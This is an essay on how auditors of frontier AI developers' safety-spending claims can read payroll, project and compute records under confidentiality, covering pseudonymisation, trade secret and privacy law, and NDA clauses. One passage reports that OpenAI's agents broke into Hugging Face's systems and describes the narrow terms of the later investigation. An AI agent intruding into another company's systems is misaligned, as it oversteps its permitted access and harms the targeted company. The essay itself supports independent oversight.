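# Confidentiality Protections for Auditors Examining Frontier AI Developers' Internal Records

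## Which records an auditor would need and why developers keep them secret

In an audit, an outside person or firm checks a claim against the records behind it and reports a conclusion to people who cannot see those records. Companies have long let financial auditors examine their records this way. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do the same to support a claim about how much it devotes to safety in staff, projects or computing. Developers keep the relevant records secret, often for good reason. Confidentiality protections are the contracts, laws and working arrangements that let an auditor read such records without passing the secrets on.

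### The parties to an audit

Accountants' standards for this kind of work distinguish three parties. The developer makes the claim and holds the records. The auditor examines the records and forms a conclusion. The reader of the report, who may be an investor, a regulator, a customer or a member of the public, relies on that conclusion. Most of the difficulty arises because the reader has to trust an opinion about evidence they cannot see.

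In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to AI. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information". They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing used to train a model. A check on safety spending is verification in this sense.

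Their proposal only partly fits a spending audit. They want auditors to cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, weak information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They do not list how a company divides its budget among these risks, although they say auditors should be able to see compute allocation. They also stress that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and the industry has no agreed rule about which work counts as safety spending.

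By late 2026 outside evaluators had begun to work inside developers. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have employee-like access at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, signed agreements with four assessors in November, and that their first work concerns alignment (whether models act as their developers intend) and safeguards. None of these evaluators has announced an audit of safety spending, and nobody else appears to have carried one out.

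### Why public information cannot settle a spending claim

Most of developers' public claims about the resources they put into safety are hard to assess. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. Two months later Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, with no figure for how many already worked on them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but it is unclear what the money will buy.

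Percentages can mislead too. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the 20% comes on top of the work being monitored, monitoring takes 20 parts in 120, or about 17% of the combined total rather than a fifth, and only on the systems it covers.

Outsiders have instead tried to estimate how many people developers employ on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked the large developers for the size of their safety staff. They declined, so she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4%. Three of the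 four companies called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, so a count of 119 people "materially understates" the real number. This may well be true, but nobody outside the company can tell, because the answer depends on the daily work of several thousand people, which LinkedIn profiles don't reliably show.

Financial filings can supply the company-wide totals needed to calculate safety's share of resources, but not the amounts that went to safety. Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering listed computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and a headcount of about 5,300, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A reader would still need to know how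 much of that spending and how many of those employees were devoted to safety.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why such a question is hard to settle. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), ten current and former employees said the company had shifted resources from experimental work towards ChatGPT. Its chief research officer replied that long-term, foundational research still received most of its computing and investment. Both accounts could be accurate, depending on what "foundational" includes. The dispute was about research in general, but a claim about safety would be hard to settle for the same reason.

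### An invented developer

A fictional developer, with invented figures, will serve as an example. It has 2,000 staff and used 100 million accelerator-hours of research compute in one year. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, and research compute is all computing except what serves customers. The total is roughly what 11,400 chips would deliver running nonstop for the year.

The developer claims that 250 people, or one in eight of its staff, worked on safety, and that at least 20% of its research compute, or 20 million accelerator-hours, went to safety. At one percentage point per million accelerator-hours, counting a single 5-million-hour training run as safety work when it was not would raise a true share of 15% to a reported 20%.

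### Payroll, project and compute records

Payroll records show whom the developer paid, how much, and which team they were in. An auditor can use them to check that the 250 people exist, that they drew a salary for the whole year, and that the total was 2,000. Payroll is much weaker evidence of what anyone worked on. Many AI researchers have a general title such as "member of technical staff", and if safety work is spread across teams, as Anthropic says its own is, a count by team will miss some of it. The count can also include people who are in a safety team but spend half their week on a product launch.

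A payroll leak hurts employees first, by exposing their pay and perhaps their bank details or periods of sick leave. It also hurts the developer, because a rival could use a list of its safety researchers and their salaries to recruit them. The public has less at stake, though an attacker trying to steal a model could use the records to choose which employees to send forged emails. Financial auditors routinely handle payroll, which makes them a better precedent than the evaluators of 2026. Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Such a colleague would not ordinarily see other people's pay.

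Project records show who worked on what, and why. They include proposals, approvals, staffing plans, progress notes and the messages in which managers gave their reasons. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" before a project can start, which should leave records that an auditor can check. Auditors need to see the reasons because the same experiment can serve two purposes. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably may reduce the risk of harm, and it also makes a better product. Without project records, an auditor would have to rely on the developer's own description of why it did the work.

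Of the three kinds of record, these would probably do the most harm if they leaked. A rival could learn which methods work and, almost as usefully, which experiments failed and need no repeating. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect what Mathur calls its "algorithmic secrets". The records may also contain employees' frank comments about colleagues or objections to decisions. Some of this secrecy protects the public. Developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as Brundage and colleagues note, because the details would help people who want to make them. A team that builds defences against such misuse has to write down how the misuse would work, so the records that best prove a safety project was real may be among the most useful to an attacker.

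Compute records are logs and bills showing which project used how much computing hardware, and when. A typical log entry would give a job number, a user, a project code, the number of chips, and the start and finish times. The auditor of the invented developer would add up the hours under each safety project and compare the sum with 20 million. The auditor would also need the project records, because the log alone can't show whether the project codes mean what they appear to mean.

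A leak of computing logs would hurt the developer most. A rival who saw a year of them could work out how large the next model is, when its training began, how often runs failed and roughly how much computing each line of research used. According to Infobae, Anthropic gives information about computing and training as its example of commercially sensitive material. Employees are exposed only slightly, through user names that reveal who worked on what and at what hours. The risk to the public comes mainly from the technical details, because a thief could use a log to identify the cluster holding an unreleased model.

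### The legal test for a trade secret

Developers often describe all of this material as trade secrets, but a company's label does not make information a trade secret in law. Under the United States' Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, adopted the same year, sets much the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect that secrecy.

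The invented developer's compute logs would very likely qualify as trade secrets. Rivals would pay for them but cannot obtain them lawfully, and the developer keeps them on locked systems. Its published claim of 20% clearly does not qualify, because anyone can read it. The true number of safety staff is a closer case. Anyone may compile an estimate from public profiles, as Glass.ai did, but developers complained that the result was wrong, which suggests that the real figure is harder to find. The figure would also need to have economic value to a rival, which is uncertain.

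A developer that shows its logs to an auditor risks losing trade secret protection for them. If the auditor has not promised confidentiality and owes no duty of confidence under any law or professional code, the auditor may repeat what the logs contain. A rival who hears it has usually done nothing unlawful, because nobody broke a duty or stole anything. Once the information is generally known in the industry, it is no longer secret, and no court can restore its secrecy. Even if the auditor stays silent, the developer has weakened its position, because a defendant in a later lawsuit can cite the unrestricted disclosure as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care to protect the secret.

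The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect its confidentiality loses the property right in it. The case concerned data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency. Courts sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances, so an owner who discloses a secret without a signed confidentiality agreement does not always lose that right, but a developer's lawyers will not want to depend on this.

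Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. An auditor who examined several developers in turn, as financial auditors do with their clients, would raise the same worry about compute records.

Trade secret law protects only the developer's own interest, so a developer can choose to share its logs. It is not similarly free to share its employees' personal details, which privacy law protects for the employees' sake. It also should not treat instructions that could help someone make a weapon as its own property to risk, whatever their commercial value.

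### Secrecy that protects against embarrassment

Some secrecy serves none of these interests. A developer whose true safety share was 9% would understandably prefer that nobody learned it, but that is no reason to keep the number from the auditor or the conclusion from the reader. One way to identify this kind of secrecy is to ask who could use the information, and how. A rival could use the date of the next training run to time its own release, and an attacker could use a description of a gap in the safeguards. Secrecy protects the developer only from embarrassment if the only harm from disclosure is that readers would learn something true and think less of the developer.

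The developers' refusal to give Mint their safety headcounts seems hard to justify on grounds of privacy or competition, because a total names no employee, describes no method and would be of little use to a rival. The columnist took the silence as a sign that safety might not be the priority the companies claim. The silence offers less support for that than it appears to, because a company whose safety work is spread across many teams may have no reliable figure, or may expect any figure to start an argument over definitions. A developer that has already published a percentage has less excuse for secrecy, since an auditor could confirm or reject the claim while revealing little more.

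Developers can reasonably answer that embarrassment costs them money. Customers leave, recruits go elsewhere, and a company about to sell shares depends heavily on its reputation. This harm is real, but it comes from correcting a false impression, which is what readers want an audit to do. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors, has published terms that make a similar distinction. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

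A single sentence in a record often contains both commercially sensitive and embarrassing information. Suppose a manager at the invented developer wrote that a safety team received a third of the computing power it had asked for because an unreleased model needed the rest. The model's name and timing are commercially sensitive, while the shortfall is embarrassing and directly relevant to the 20% claim. The developer has a fair case for hiding the model's name from outside readers, but it has no fair case for hiding the shortfall from the auditor.

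## Deciding what the auditor sees

An auditor can check the invented developer's claim without reading most of what is in its files. Under the principle that privacy lawyers call data minimisation, an organisation should collect, use and pass on only the information a task requires. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives similar advice on security grounds. It recommends that outside evaluators request only the access their work requires, and that developers make it technically difficult to extract anything more. The advice was written with model testers in mind, and it should be easier to follow in a spending audit, which needs only a few facts from each record.

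The developer and the auditor would first write down the exact claim the auditor will test, then list the fields needed to test it. A field is one column of a record, such as a name or a start date. The developer would remove or code everything else. Before the work begins, they would also agree on how the auditor can see an original record when the coded version isn't enough.

### The claim and the fields

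The claim that 250 people worked on safety could mean that 250 people were in safety teams on the last day of the year, that 250 people did some safety work during the year, or that the hours spent on safety added up to 250 full-time jobs. If 100 of the 250 spent only half their time on safety, the full-time equivalent is 200, and the share falls from one in eight to one in ten. A count by team requires only each person's team and dates of employment, while a count by time also requires records of how people divided their weeks. The developer therefore has to choose a meaning before anyone can list the fields the auditor needs.

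The developer also has to state which twelve months the compute claim covers, which work counts as safety, and whether "research compute" includes failed runs and chips that a team reserved but left idle.

For a headcount by team and a share of accelerator-hours, the extract (the reduced copy that the developer prepares) might look like this:

| Record | Kept | Coded or made less precise | Left out |
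|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Months paid; full-time or part-time | Name; team | Salary, bank details, home address, sick leave |
| Projects | Approval date; requesting team | Project name; purpose | Methods, results, names of unreleased models |
| Compute | Accelerator-hours | User; project; chip type; date, given only as a quarter | Job settings, cluster name, exact times |

A field belongs in the extract only if the auditor needs it to calculate the total or to classify an entry as safety work or other work. Sick leave and home addresses do not meet this test.

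### Different people for different records

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes access in tiers. Generalist auditors would read policies, staff records and finance records through the company's ordinary systems. Technical evaluators would see the most dangerous material, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only in a clean room, a controlled place or computing environment where people can examine records but not freely take them away.

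The proposal concerns internal auditors, who report to the company's own board. It ranks records mainly by how much a leak would damage security, which explains why payroll is in the lowest tier, but letting an outsider read payroll raises a privacy problem that the ranking leaves out. In a spending audit, it would make sense to give payroll to one or two people who don't need to see anything technical, and to give compute and project records to others who can understand them. A lead auditor could then join the results by code. Dividing the records this way would limit what a careless or dishonest team member could leak.

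Hurel and colleagues rate access to computing infrastructure as a high risk for stolen credentials and for access that continues after the work has ended. Giving the auditor an extract instead of a login avoids both risks. They rate the same access as a low risk for helping someone reconstruct a model's capabilities, but they were considering hardware and server details, so that rating is weak evidence about the risk from a year of job logs.

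### Payroll and the key

The developer pseudonymises the records by replacing each name with a staff code, such as S-0417, and keeps a key that lists which code belongs to which name. The codes should be random. If the developer computed them from email addresses with a fixed formula, anyone who learned the formula could apply it to likely addresses and match the results to the codes. Each person also needs the same code in the payroll, project and compute records. Otherwise the auditor can't check that the people in a safety team worked on safety projects.

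The auditor usually doesn't need to see salaries. The claim is about people, so a mark showing that the developer paid S-0417 each month is enough. If the developer had instead claimed to spend $125 million a year on safety salaries, pay bands would give a rough check. If 250 people were in bands $100,000 wide and the auditor counted each person at the middle of their band, the total could be wrong by at most $12.5 million, or 10%. The top band may have to be wider so that it includes several people rather than one easily identified executive.

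The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, expects organisations to store the key separately from the coded records, according to Taylor Wessing's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025). The developer's human resources department is the obvious holder because it already knows the names, but a developer that holds the only key could change it. If the auditor asked for the file behind S-0417, the developer could produce the file of a different employee who really did work on safety. A law firm could guard against this by keeping a sealed copy of the key, made before the auditor picks any codes. The auditor should not keep a copy, because a single theft would then expose both the records and the names.

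### What data protection law asks

Data protection law still applies when the developer replaces names with codes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) took the view that coded data remain personal if the key can be used to link them to an individual, even when someone other than the data's holder has the key.

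The EU's highest court later took a less absolute view, in a case that resembles an audit. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank and passed some to Deloitte, an auditing and advisory company. According to Goodwin's *Personal Data or Not* (2025), the agency sent 1,104 forms with codes in place of names and kept the only key. Some of the people complained that nobody had told them their comments would be shared with Deloitte. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. It also held that the agency's duty to inform people did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them, because the duty arose when the agency collected the comments.

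The regulation in that case binds EU institutions, but its obligations are similar to the GDPR's, as Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) points out. A developer with staff in Europe should therefore expect to tell them that an auditor will receive their data, even in coded form. The auditor would also be unwise to treat the extract as anonymous, because Deloitte had no key, whereas an auditor can see some of the originals under an agreed procedure and may work in the same building as the people in them.

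In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation, which Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes as open for comment until 30 October. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* lists the draft's three criteria: no combination of details isolates one person, nobody can link the data to another dataset about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about that person. The audit extract fails the second criterion because its codes are meant to connect payroll with the other records. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a failure calls for further analysis but does not settle whether the data is anonymous. The same draft notes that people are easier to identify from individual records with many detailed fields, which is another reason to keep the list of fields short.

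California's rules have a similar effect. The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employee records since January 2023, when an exemption for employers expired. A company may use and share personal information only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the information, or to another compatible purpose that it has disclosed. Companies collect payroll data to pay people, so a developer would be safer telling staff about outside audits in its privacy notice before the first audit begins.

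### How totals leak

Removing names and salaries achieves little if the extract still contains totals for small groups. Suppose a safety team of five has a payroll of $4.0 million in one quarter and $3.1 million in the next, after one person leaves. If nobody else's pay changed, that person's quarterly pay was $0.9 million. Colleagues know who left, so anyone in the company who saw both totals could work out that person's salary.

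A common remedy is to withhold totals for groups below a minimum size, say ten people. This keeps readers from working out a revealing average, but it doesn't stop them from subtracting one total from another. If a 40-person department's payroll falls from $24.0 million to $23.1 million when one person leaves, readers can infer that the person was paid $0.9 million. Withholding a small team's total also fails if the extract gives the department's total and those of all its other teams.

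Rounding works better. Rounded to the nearest half-million, the five-person totals become $4.0 million and $3.0 million, and a reader can tell only that the person earned between $0.5 million and $1.5 million. The developer can leave out payroll totals if the claim is about headcount. If the claim is about money, one annual figure for all 250 safety staff would reveal much less than quarterly figures for each team.

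### Project descriptions

Project names often reveal what the research is about, so the developer should replace them with neutral codes such as P-117. The auditor then needs a short description of the project's purpose to decide whether P-117 is safety work. The developer and auditor are likely to argue more about this description than about any other field.

The 5-million-hour training run could lift the invented developer's safety share from 15% to 20%. The developer might describe it as "research to improve model reliability". That would tell a rival nothing, but it wouldn't help the auditor either, because the phrase fits a product improvement equally well. A full description would name the unreleased model and explain the new training method. A middle option might read: "Trains a model to ask before it takes actions that its user has not authorised. The safety team requested the run.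 The product team will also use the result." A rival would learn which problem the developer is working on, probably one it shares, but not how the developer is solving it. The auditor would learn that the run served two purposes, and could apply whatever rule for shared work the parties had written into the claim.

This won't work for every project, because sometimes the valuable idea is the question itself, and a sentence stating the purpose gives it away. The developer should then either show the auditor the full file under stricter conditions or leave the project's hours out of its safety total. Work on defences against weapons misuse is often easier to handle, because revealing its purpose is rarely dangerous. An auditor can confirm that a team built a filter for requests about biological weapons without reading the requests.

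The amount of detail the auditor sees about a project can depend on the project's size. A project of 100,000 accelerator-hours out of a total of 100 million changes the safety share by a tenth of a percentage point, so one line about it is usually enough. The auditor might read the original proposal for every project above a million hours. Fifty mislabeled small projects would still add up to five points, so the auditor would need to see more than one line about some of those too.

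Documents alone can support a limited conclusion. Gomez and colleagues describe how METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether outsiders could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to be dangerous. METR worked from documentation, without access to the model's weights. But METR was assessing a method, which a document can describe in full. A spending auditor has to find out what people did, and Gomez and colleagues consider interviews, walkthroughs and internal communications essential for this. A proposal that a researcher wrote months before the audit to obtain computing time is better evidence than a description the developer wrote for the audit.

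Internal messages also raise privacy law issues. The Court of Justice regarded a personal opinion as necessarily linked to the person who holds it. An engineer's written objection to a decision is therefore likely to be the engineer's personal data when the developer holds it, even if a code replaces the signature.

### What a rival could read in the compute records

A rival who saw the compute records could estimate the size of a training run with one multiplication. Suppose that one project used 10 million accelerator-hours and that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% utilisation, meaning that they do 40% of the work they could do in theory:

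10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

This is roughly the size of a training run for a large model, although training the newest models probably takes more operations. For comparison, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

A rival would learn more from exact times. If it knew that the 10 million hours fell within 60 days, it could calculate that about 6,900 chips were running at once, and it could guess at a release date from when the run ended. The auditor doesn't need exact times for most jobs, because quarterly totals by project are enough to calculate a share of the year's hours.

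The extract has to show the type of chip in some form. Suppose the safety projects ran on old chips that were a quarter as fast as everyone else's. They would have 20% of the accelerator-hours but less than 6% of the computing, since 20 million hours on the slow chips equal 5 million on the fast ones. The developer could hide which chips it owns by giving only each type's relative speed, with the fastest set at 1.

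### Shares in place of amounts

Because the claim is a percentage, the developer could try to hide the absolute amounts by multiplying every entry by the same secret number. If the number were 0.37, the 20 million safety hours would become 7.4 million and the 100 million total hours would become 37 million. The share would still be 20%, and the auditor could confirm it without learning the size of any project.

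This disguise is weak, however, because anyone who knew the true size of one job could work out the secret number and recover the sizes of all the others. Published shares have a similar weakness if outsiders can estimate the total from the developer's accounts. If they know the total is 100 million hours, for example, they can calculate that a 10% share is 10 million hours.

The auditor needs to check that the records are complete, and scaling would also prevent that. Suppose the developer had left a 25-million-hour product run out of the records. The true share would be 20 million of 125 million hours, or 16%, yet the figures in the scaled extract would still agree with one another. The auditor could find the gap by comparing the real total with a cloud provider's bill, but a scaled total can't be compared with a bill in real hours. Shares may be enough for the published report, but the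 auditor should see the real amounts, in a clean room if necessary.

### Who prepares the extract

Under this procedure, the developer still controls much of what the auditor reads. It writes the descriptions, assigns the codes and decides which rows to include. It could merge a product project with a safety project, or leave a large run out of the total, without forging any documents.

Research on audits of AI models suggests this worry is reasonable. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite earlier work in which audited parties could manipulate the evidence, so the evidence itself needed testing. In one of their own experiments, on 1,500 small models, a simulated auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the model's inner workings helped the auditor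 more than extra queries or computing power did. Payroll files are very different from neural networks, but an auditor who distrusts an extract probably also gains more from seeing the originals than from receiving a longer extract.

The best reply to the objection is that the developer may prepare the extract as long as the auditor can check it against the original records. The developer hands over a coded list of every employee, project and computing job, and cannot change the list afterwards. The auditor picks entries and traces each one to its source, such as a bank payment, a dated approval or the raw log. The developer doesn't know which entries the auditor will pick, so the auditor could discover any false one. Most employees also keep their privacy. If the auditor opens 40 of 2,000 staff files, the auditor sees the other 1,960 employees only as codes.

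This reply depends on the list being complete, since sampling from a list can't reveal a project that the developer left off it. The auditor therefore also has to check outside records, such as cloud bills, against the list. Tracing is even less effective at detecting labels that overstate a project's safety purpose. If researchers knew that safety projects got computing time more easily, their original proposals may exaggerate that purpose as much as the extract does.

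Before the auditor sees the list, the parties should agree on the terms for access to the original records. The auditor should choose the entries, and the developer should have to produce the originals quickly, perhaps within two working days, leaving little time to rewrite a file. Narrow terms can severely limit an inquiry. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. A spending auditor working under similar terms could check only what the developer had expected to show.

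Some refusals will be justified, for instance where a file contains medical details or weapons information, and the auditor may be able to accept a substitute. If no substitute will do, the auditor should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker form of conclusion, and explain how the missing evidence affects it. Gomez and colleagues give this advice for technical records, but it fits a spending audit too.

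## Writing the nondisclosure agreement

Once the developer and the auditor have agreed which records the auditor will see, they need a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what the auditor may do with those records and whom the auditor may tell. No developer appears to have published an NDA for a spending audit. The closest public text is the set of contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, posted on 19 November 2025. Those contracts are with outside testers who assess models before release, so some of the terms would be poorly suited to an audit of payroll and computing.

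A drafter usually meets the clauses in this order:

| Clause | Protects the developer most | Protects the audit most | Workable middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Everything the auditor sees or writes | Only records the developer has marked | All non-public records, but not the conclusion or the limits on the work |
| Permitted use | This audit only | Any audit or research | This audit, its quality review and any later dispute about it |
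| Who may see it | People the developer approves | Anyone the auditor chooses | Named people, whom the developer can reject only for a stated conflict |
| Duration | Forever | Two years | Two years for ordinary business facts, longer for trade secrets and personal data |
| Return or destruction | The auditor hands over everything | The auditor keeps everything | Records go back; working papers stay in secure storage |
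| Remedies | A large fixed sum for any breach | Proven losses up to a low cap | Court orders against leaks, and a cap that deliberate leaks remove |
| Work for rivals | None during the audit or for two years after | No limits | Other audits allowed, but no advice to rivals for a year |

### Confidential information and its permitted use

OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes anything about its business, finances, technology or research that a tester receives or can access while doing the work. It also includes the tester's work product and the terms of the contract. It excludes information that is already public through no fault of the tester, that the tester already had, or that someone else was free to pass on.

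If the invented developer copied this definition, the auditor's finding that the safety share was 15% instead of 20% would be confidential, and the auditor could not tell readers which restrictions the contract had imposed. OpenAI's testers may publish research based on their work only after the company has reviewed the text and approved it in writing, which OpenAI describes as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One excerpt makes an exception for results obtained from a publicly released version of the technology, so a tester who disagrees with OpenAI can wait for the release and run the test again. A spending auditor can't do this, because the developer will never release its payroll.

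Developers have since accepted looser terms. METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

A better clause would protect all non-public information, not only marked documents, because conversations can't be marked. It would then list what the auditor may always say. For example, it could allow two disclosures that don't reveal the contents of a record: "The auditor may state whether the evidence supports the claim, and may describe the kinds of record it requested but did not receive."

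The permitted-use clause limits what the auditor may do with the information. OpenAI's testers may use it only to perform services for OpenAI. A spending auditor also needs to show it to a colleague who checks the quality of the work, and to rely on it if someone later challenges the conclusion. Some NDAs let people use whatever they remember. A developer should refuse this, because an expert who has read a project file may remember the one idea that made the project valuable. The auditor can reasonably ask to reuse its own methods, such as a way of matching job logs to cloud bills.

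The clause should also name the AI tools the auditor may use. An auditor who pasted one developer's computing logs into a rival's chatbot would send them to the rival's servers.

### The people who may see the records

Evaluators already limit access within their own organisations. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. A spending auditor could treat a payroll file the same way.

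The list of names must include anyone the auditor brings in from outside. For its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR contracted Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. He had publicly urged an investigation, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. An unrestricted veto would let the developer reject such a person for being critical, but with no check at all, the auditor could bring in someone who owns shares in a rival. The compromise is to let the developer object in writing to a specific conflict of interest, and to let the auditor report the objection. Each person should also sign the agreement personally, because people change employers and take what they know with them.

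### Duration, return and destruction

One of OpenAI's excerpts ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. Another excerpt sets no end date. The excerpts use different names for the parties, so they may come from different contracts, and the two-year limit may not apply to every tester.

A two-year confidentiality term is reasonable for an ordinary business fact such as last year's total headcount. It is too short for an employee's pay or sick leave, which may not be a trade secret but is no less private after two years. Privacy law would still apply after the contract expired, but the agreement should set its own rule for personal data rather than rely on that law. Instructions that could help someone make a weapon should also stay confidential indefinitely.

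Developers usually want every document back at the end of the audit. This is fair for their own records but not for working papers, the auditor's record of the evidence and reasoning behind its conclusion. Without them, the auditor could not defend the conclusion or show that it had done the work. US accountants must keep the working papers of a public company audit for seven years. Working papers also contain interview notes, so a developer that received them would learn what each employee had told the auditor.

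An auditor who signs a developer's ordinary supplier contract could unknowingly give up control of its working papers. Anthropic's *Inbound services agreement*, its standard terms for contractors, defines "Developed IP" to include intellectual property that a contractor creates in connection with the agreement. A definition like this could easily cover working papers, so an audit agreement should state that the auditor owns them. It could require the auditor to delete copied payroll and log files within, say, 60 days and to keep the working papers encrypted for seven years. The working papers would record which entries the auditor tested and what it found, with codes in place of names.

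### Remedies for a breach

A leak of the compute records could cost the developer far more than any evaluator could pay. The developer may therefore ask for a large fixed sum for every breach. US courts often refuse to enforce such a sum if it is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, but the threat alone could make a small nonprofit withhold an unwelcome finding. But if the agreement caps the auditor's liability at a very low amount, a careless auditor would lose little from a breach.

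If the auditor has $10 million of insurance, the parties could cap its liability for accidental leaks at that amount and leave it unlimited for deliberate ones. The developer should also be able to ask a court to stop a leak before it spreads, which is usually worth more than compensation afterwards. To prevent the developer from using this power to suppress the audit's conclusion, the agreement could require it to identify the protected fact it wants withheld, and a claim that the report harms its reputation would not be enough.

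### Work for rivals

A developer may want to forbid an auditor from working for rivals, because the auditor could carry secrets to them, but a broad ban would do more harm than good. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor barred from all but one would depend on that one for most of its income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial and operational independence among the qualities Anthropic expects of evaluators. A ban would also prevent one auditor from applying the same definition of safety work to several companies, which readers would need to compare them fairly. METR has examined incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

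Financial auditors handle the same problem by assigning separate teams to competing clients. A firm auditing spending could do the same, and could bar anyone who has read the project or compute records from advising a rival on research or computing for a year. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop individuals from taking a job with a competitor. Courts are more likely to uphold a restriction on what the firm may do, which they would judge by whether it is reasonable.

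An auditor's other business with the developer threatens its independence at least as much. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the labs they assess. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An accountant with a comparable stake in a client's success would often have to decline the audit.

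### Contract and professional secrecy

Accountants would owe a duty of confidence even if the NDA were badly drafted. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) forbids members in public practice to disclose confidential client information without the client's specific consent, with exceptions such as valid subpoenas and reviews of the accountant's work. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), on which many countries base their own rules, also forbids accountants to use such information for their own or anyone else's advantage. That duty continues after the work ends. An accountant who breaks the rules can be disciplined by the profession and may lose their licence, whether or not the client can prove a loss.

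Most AI evaluators have no equivalent code or licence. An evaluator may have strict policies of its own, but it can change them, and a developer can usually enforce only what the evaluator has signed. A developer that hires an accounting firm for a spending audit is therefore protected by the firm's professional obligations as well as by the contract. But the firm's staff may not be able to judge whether a training run was safety research, and any outside specialists it brings in may be bound only by contract.

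Accountants bound by professional secrecy still need an agreement. Under the AICPA rule, they could not publish a finding drawn from confidential records without the developer's consent, and it is safest to get that consent before anyone knows the result. The codes also differ on when accountants may report a client's serious offences to an authority. IESBA's allows it in some circumstances, while the AICPA's generally requires the client's consent unless the law compels disclosure.

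### Reports the agreement cannot forbid

Suppose the auditor finds emails showing that the hypothetical developer's executives knew the safety share was 9% when they stated it as 20% in a stock prospectus. This could be securities fraud, and the NDA can't lawfully stop the auditor's staff from telling the authorities.

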